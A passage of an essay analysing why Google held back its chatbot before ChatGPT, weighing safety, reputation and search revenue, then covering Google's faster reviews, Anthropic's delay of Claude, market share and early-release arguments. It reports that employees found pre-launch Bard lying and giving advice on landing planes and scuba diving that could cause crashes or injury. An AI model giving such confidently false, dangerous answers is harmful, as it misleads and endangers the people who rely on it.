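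Thibault Sottiaux, who worked at DeepMind and now leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has made the most direct claim that Google was protecting its business. In August 2026 he replied on X to a post about Dean's podcast remarks. *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！* (Jay, 2026) quotes him as saying that a chatbot called LMChat was essentially ChatGPT a year early. Sottiaux, who had been on the team, said Google was too nervous to release it and did not allow DeepMind to launch products that might disrupt Google's business.

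Such a rule would have blocked LMChat however safe it was, as we would expect if Google was protecting its revenue. IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026) says that Google shelved LMChat because it feared the chatbot would compete with search. But the words that Jay quotes don't specify what Google was nervous about, and a rule about what DeepMind could launch would not have prevented Google from launching a chatbot itself. Sottiaux also took LMChat to be the chatbot Dean had described, but Dean had named Meena, which came from a different part of the company. Sottiaux was close to the project, but he was recalling it years later and now works for the competitor that his story makes look bold. Jay also mentions a biography in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, gives the opposite account, that many people had seen the power of language models and Altman released one without regard for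 safety.

Employees cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer had also noticed the conflict with advertising. They said staff had sent memos for years proposing chat in search, but they understood why Google was in no hurry. A single answer would leave less space for ads and could make Google more liable if it was harmful or plagiarised. A former researcher said Google did not want the responsibility of giving people one authoritative answer. That reluctance could come from concern for safety, reputation or the search business.

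Timnit Gebru helped to lead Google's ethical AI team until late 2020 and is one of the company's best-known critics. She says Google fired her over a paper on the risks of language models, which Google disputes. She thinks Google was slow to release a chatbot because it had no business incentive strong enough to justify a risk to its reputation, until ChatGPT gave it one. "Now they might think it's a threat to their core business," she said, "so maybe they should take a risk." By her account, managers had no reason to push for a chatbot because it offered little profit and some chance of scandal. This could be true even if nobody at Google deliberately suppressed a product to protect search ads.

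Some evidence suggests that search revenue was not the main motive. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, told the Journal that the company had been running internal demonstrations of search with generated answers since early 2022, well before ChatGPT. Google had also kept its image generators from general release, although they took no searches away. Meta was cautious too, despite having no comparable search business, so large companies evidently had other reasons to be nervous. It released a chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, but its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said people found it boring "because it was made safe". In November 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a tool for summarising research, after three days of criticism.

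### Google's reviews after ChatGPT

Google changed its review process within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, The New York Times described a company slide presentation that set out a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. Google would also let development teams conduct some reviews themselves and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted.

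Google still prioritized accurate facts, safety and removing misinformation for a planned version of search with a chatbot. For other products it set a lower standard, aiming to curb hate, danger and misinformation without preventing them entirely. The presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the primary risks. These are mostly legal risks to Google, though a leak of personal data would also harm the person whose data was leaked. Google had also compared its tools for detecting hateful, sexual or violent text with OpenAI's published figures and found its own tools worse in every category.

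Bloomberg reported on the consequences in April 2023, drawing on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. According to the story, which Insurance Journal carried as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Google's leaders decided the previous December that the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". This is almost exactly what we would expect if Google was worried about its reputation.

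That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored its products on several measures before launch. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. The group might otherwise have wanted 99%.

Google asked employees to test Bard shortly before opening it to the public. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee wrote "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal message group. Nearly 7,000 people saw it, and many agreed. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled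 a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

Gennai disputed that it was her decision alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* later carried a harsher allegation, from one anonymous source, that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses.

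Complaints about a launch tend to come from the people who opposed it. Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots, and reviewers found it tamer than Bing. Bard may also have been much safer than the LaMDA of 2021. If so, part of what changed was the product, and a company that cared about harm could have held back LaMDA and still released Bard.

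But Google's explanations show that its standard for release also changed. The company told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Public excitement doesn't make a wrong answer about scuba diving less dangerous, but it does make people more forgiving and increases the business a company could lose by staying out of the market.

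Google's conduct after ChatGPT therefore counts against preventing harm to users as its main motive, though that may have been one of several. It doesn't show whether reputation or revenue mattered more, because either would have given Google a reason to speed up. The earlier refusals favour reputation, since they covered small trials that could not have hurt search. Safety also had little institutional power at Google. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in sensitive areas and the cloud business, and Gebru recalled that her team was lucky to be invited to a meeting. The third premise, that responsibility was the main motive, is the weakest of the three.

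### Anthropic's delay of Claude

Anthropic, a startup founded by former OpenAI employees, also held back a chatbot it had built before ChatGPT came out. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* that by the summer of 2022 the company had about 50 staff and had finished training the first Claude. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later said the company was "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month Google released Bard. NDTV quotes Amodei as saying that the wait was "very commercially expensive" and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

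This looks like a costly signal, an act that supports a stated motive because it would be expensive for someone who lacked that motive. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, analysed such signals in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defines them as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down, and describes four kinds:

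- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall in the future, as with continuing checks on an AI system.
- Reducible costs come at the start too, but the sender can recover them over time, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

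In the brief, Anthropic's delay counts as an installment cost, since the company would keep losing business because of it. Google's AI Principles, and its 2021 promise to double its AI ethics staff, come closer to tying hands. The principles had some effect, if Nemade is right about why Google refused to release Meena. But Google had never publicly promised to withhold a chatbot until it met a particular standard, so it had no promise to break when it sped up.

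Anthropic also released its chatbot soon after a rival did, and under the simple prediction this would be evidence against a concern for harm. But Anthropic said it was worried about starting a race, which is no longer much of a reason to hold back once another company has started one. Ghahramani may have meant something similar when he said he didn't want Google to be "the people driving that". That might excuse Google for launching after ChatGPT, but not for accepting lower scores on fairness.

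Amodei's account also has weaknesses. He was speaking years later, as head of a company that markets itself on safety, and in 2022 he could not have known how valuable it would be to go first. A decision is evidence of a motive only to the extent that the person expected to lose by it. Anthropic at least had no search business to protect and little reputation to lose, so the two main rival explanations for Google's caution hardly apply to it. Outsiders got a better chance to judge Anthropic's motives in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model the day it announced that decision.

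Google's wait was much weaker evidence of concern for users. Google had not foreseen the demand for chatbots, so before November 2022 it probably did not think it was giving up much by waiting. Waiting also protected its reputation and its advertising business, so even a company with no concern for users would have had good reasons to hold back its chatbot.

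## Whether caution cost Google its lead

People who say that Google was too cautious and fell behind usually mean that OpenAI reached the market first, had the better model and won the most users. Google's caution about releasing a chatbot explains only the first of these directly. It explains much less about why Google's models were worse, because a company can train an excellent model and keep it private. The number of users depends on timing and quality, but also on habit, price and how easily people come across the product.

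### How OpenAI found the demand

When the hosts of Hard Fork asked Pichai in 2023 whether ChatGPT had surprised him, he credited OpenAI with "finding something with a product market fit". This was a substantial concession. Google's researchers could measure whether a chatbot's replies made sense, but somebody had to release one to find out that millions of people wanted it even though it often got things wrong.

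OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to be a hit either. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that about 200 people tested ChatGPT before its release, and that OpenAI had to pay them to use it. GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, and next to it OpenAI's staff saw mostly flaws in the older model behind ChatGPT. Brockman saw the November launch as a test of the computing systems that GPT-4 would need the following March. Demand then overwhelmed those systems, including the login system, which suggests that he isn't just being modest in hindsight.

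Google arguably had a better hint than OpenAI that people would enjoy a chatbot, since its own employees had enjoyed chatting with Meena, but they were unusual users. When an interviewer asked Pichai in September 2022 who Google's competitors were, he named several large companies but not OpenAI, as Hard Fork co-host Kevin Roose later reminded him.

This makes product-market fit, the reason Pichai gave The Wall Street Journal, a weak excuse for the earlier wait. If a company can only find that fit by releasing a product, holding the product back until it has the fit means waiting until a competitor finds it. Google had released AI Test Kitchen, but it was too restricted to reveal the fit.

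### Why Google's models were behind

Brockman's dates suggest that Google's models were behind OpenAI's before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by then, and in May 2023 Google's PaLM 2 was still 183 points below it in the Chatbot Arena ratings. That gap implied that GPT-4 would win about 74% of their contests. Releasing LaMDA a year earlier would not, on its own, have given Google a model as good as GPT-4.

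Google's research decisions probably mattered more than its caution. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a history of DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. *Book review*, a discussion of it on the forum LessWrong, says that DeepMind fell behind for a while because, around 2019, it underestimated scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers increase their size, data and computing power. Brin's admission that Google invested too little after 2017 supports this explanation. Google had also divided its effort between DeepMind and its own AI division, Google Brain.

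Caution may still have hurt the models indirectly, because a company with no product has no users to learn from. Pichai described a recent case in Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026). He said Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding, in which a model uses software tools to work through long programming tasks. He thought data from developers had been important there, and that Google had lacked the kind of product its competitors used to get it. Google was probably at a similar disadvantage with chatbots in 2022.

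### What the delay cost

Google's clearest loss was in users, though OpenAI's large advantage from starting early had partly worn off by mid-2026. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users three years after its release, and that many people treated its name as a synonym for AI. Gemini, as Google had renamed Bard, had 650 million monthly users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) cited Comscore figures showing that in January 2026 ChatGPT still handled 70% of the prompts Americans sent to seven AI assistants, and Gemini 17%. By June ChatGPT's share had fallen to 50% and Gemini's had risen to 30%. Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error, but changes this large are unlikely to be noise.

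Google also lost staff, and De Freitas and Shazeer, whose departure was expensive for the company, are the best example of caution driving people away. But caution does not explain every departure. Google lost senior AI researchers again in 2026, when it was releasing new models regularly.

Google then responded in a hurry. In March 2023 employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans after a Bard demonstration that Mollman (2023) described as "demoralizing". Pastis (2023) noted in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai* that regulators' privacy concerns delayed Bard's launch in Europe that June. Google later admitted that it had "missed the mark" with Gemini's historically inaccurate images, and its AI summaries in Search included advice to eat glue and rocks. Google might have made some of these mistakes even without hurrying. But chatbot errors still damaged its reputation, although it had waited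 partly to avoid that.

Altman has put Google's loss from its caution higher than most have. He said on the Big Technology podcast in December 2025 that OpenAI would have been "in a really bad place" if Google "had really decided to take us seriously in 2023". He thought Google could have "smash[ed]" his company, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Altman*.

Altman was talking about 2023, when ChatGPT was already out, so his remark does not concern Google's decision to keep LaMDA private. He said Google had probably the best business model in the industry and would be slow to give it up, which is the innovator's dilemma again rather than concern for safety. His claim that Google did not take OpenAI seriously that year is also odd, because Google was then rushing out Bard and reorganising its laboratories. He may have meant that Google did not rebuild Search around AI, a change that would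 have put its advertising at risk.

Altman had reasons to tell the story this way. Kantrowitz (2025) reports in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* that OpenAI's headquarters was on heightened alert over Google's latest model when Altman arrived for the interview. OpenAI also needed to raise a lot of money, and investors would like to hear that its most dangerous competitor had missed its chance.

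### Google's recovery

In June 2023, Pichai had predicted a recovery by comparing AI with mobile phones. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, Google followed with Android a year later, and within a few years Android was the most widely used phone system in the world. The comparison shows that a late entrant can win, but Google had an advantage with Android that it lacked with Bard, because phone makers badly needed something to compete with the iPhone and Google gave them Android free.

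In April 2023 Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis. Mallaby, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, said the merger went against conventional business wisdom because the two groups had competed, disliked each other and worked eight time zones apart. By his account, the combined group overtook OpenAI within two and a half years. Google's finances also helped. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reported that Google was funding its AI expansion with a smaller share of debt than the other large cloud companies, while OpenAI projected losses of $14 billion for 2026.

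Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and put it into Search the same day. Two weeks later, on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, three years and a day after ChatGPT's release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) said he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to put off other work, including advertising and AI agents.

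Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours, which may incline him to see a triumph. Google had caught up on models but not on users. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), drawing on Reuters interviews, reports that Gemini overtook its competitors only briefly before Anthropic and OpenAI passed it again. Still, Google could hardly have taken the lead at all if its caution had permanently damaged its models.

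Anthropic also delayed Claude, and probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, but four years later it has the top-ranked model. Waiting seems to have left both companies with fewer users, but not with permanently weaker technology.

### Google's position in late 2026

By April 2026 Sergey Brin was urging hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster. Google later postponed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because internal tests showed that it trailed competitors in areas such as coding, according to people who spoke to Reuters. On 5 August Pichai and Hassabis announced a reorganisation under the title *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis moved from head of Google DeepMind to chair, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over. Gemini's two original technical co-leads left to found a startup. Jeff Dean, who had defended the slow approach to staff in 2022, was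 among those leaving. People familiar with the changes told Reuters that they were part of an effort to regain the lead in models.

That effort soon brought some results. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, published a new version of its index, which combines tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points, while Google's best entry, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. The next day, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 60 points by 17 November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that day ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, just ahead of Carbon.

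Which company leads depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, which covers fields such as chip design, law and biology. They called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated". An earlier comparison by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic overall but behind it on software. Google is close to the front, but neither comparison ranks it first.

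Google announced in August that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), and Alphabet repeated the figure with its October results. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. The two figures are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but as a weekly user in only one week. OpenAI's figure also covers all its products, while Google's leaves out people who use its AI through Search.

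A service has at least as many users in a month as in any week of that month, so OpenAI must have at least 1.2 billion monthly users across its products. It is therefore probably still ahead of the Gemini app, though the size of its lead is unclear.

### What the delay did for safety

When Hard Fork asked Pichai in 2023 about Google's faster reviews, he said that Google could have released some of its products earlier and was taking its time. This is the closest he came in that interview to the claim people attribute to him, though he did not say which products he meant. The earlier delay would have helped the public only if Google had used the time to make its chatbot safer, or if other companies had also waited.

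Google used some of the delay to improve its chatbot, and Bard behaved better than the version of LaMDA that Pichai remembered as toxic. But Google lowered its standards for release soon after ChatGPT appeared, so the delay did not produce safety standards that Google kept under competition.

According to *Book review*'s summary of Mallaby's account, AI laboratories were generally cautious about releasing new models before ChatGPT. OpenAI then rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Once consumers had embraced it, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Hassabis told him that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

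Mallaby talked to about a hundred people besides Hassabis, including some who had worked with Altman, but not to Altman. In explaining the launch, Brockman said OpenAI wanted its computing systems ready for GPT-4 and didn't mention a rumour. Both explanations can be true, since the rumour might explain why OpenAI launched in November and not a month or two later.

If the rumour did have this effect, the restraint was fragile. Anthropic had a chatbot and had decided not to release it, but OpenAI evidently didn't know about that decision or didn't trust it. A company that waits privately, as Google also did, gives its competitors no reason to wait. Mallaby argued at the Council on Foreign Relations that the world is no safer if one or two laboratories are safe and the other eight are not, so governments have to enforce common standards.

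OpenAI, by contrast, argues that releasing early is itself good for safety because it gives society time to adapt. Pichai had commended OpenAI on these grounds, and when Hard Fork asked him whether OpenAI had been reckless, he said no. Stratechery's interviewer described OpenAI's wider philosophy as releasing things and reacting to what happens, based on evidence instead of theory.

The argument is strongest for weak systems. A chatbot that invents facts can hurt people, but society can learn from it much more safely than from a system that can break into computer networks. On this view, Google's delay was bad for the public, because people could have started getting used to Meena's faults in 2020 but instead met the technology in a more powerful form. Governments did pay more attention after ChatGPT. In 2023 Britain held an international AI safety summit, which Hassabis had suggested to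 the prime minister, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to study AI safety.

However, ChatGPT gave companies a reason to hurry as well as society a reason to adapt. If the race sped up more powerful systems more than it did the public's preparations, early release left people less ready. The argument for early release also does not explain why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did, since Brockman expected no great public reaction. OpenAI limited how far it followed the argument, waiting about six months after finishing GPT-4 before releasing it.

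### What might have happened otherwise

I doubt the laboratories would have stayed cautious for years without OpenAI's haste. OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in March 2023 anyway, and Brockman had expected that model to change the world. Pichai thought Google would have launched within months too. The November release probably started the race only months early. It is harder to say whether anyone could have prevented the race altogether. Mallaby leans towards thinking it was inevitable, while *Book review* questions this, noting that hostile countries have managed to cooperate on nuclear weapons.

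We also can't tell whether Google would have won ChatGPT's users by going first. If Google had released LaMDA to the public in 2021, it might have attracted hundreds of millions of regular users. It might equally have drawn brief interest, insulted some users publicly and been withdrawn, as Microsoft's Tay was, leaving Google more cautious than before. If it had succeeded, OpenAI and others would have had reason to race a year sooner, when even less was known about how to control a chatbot's behavior.
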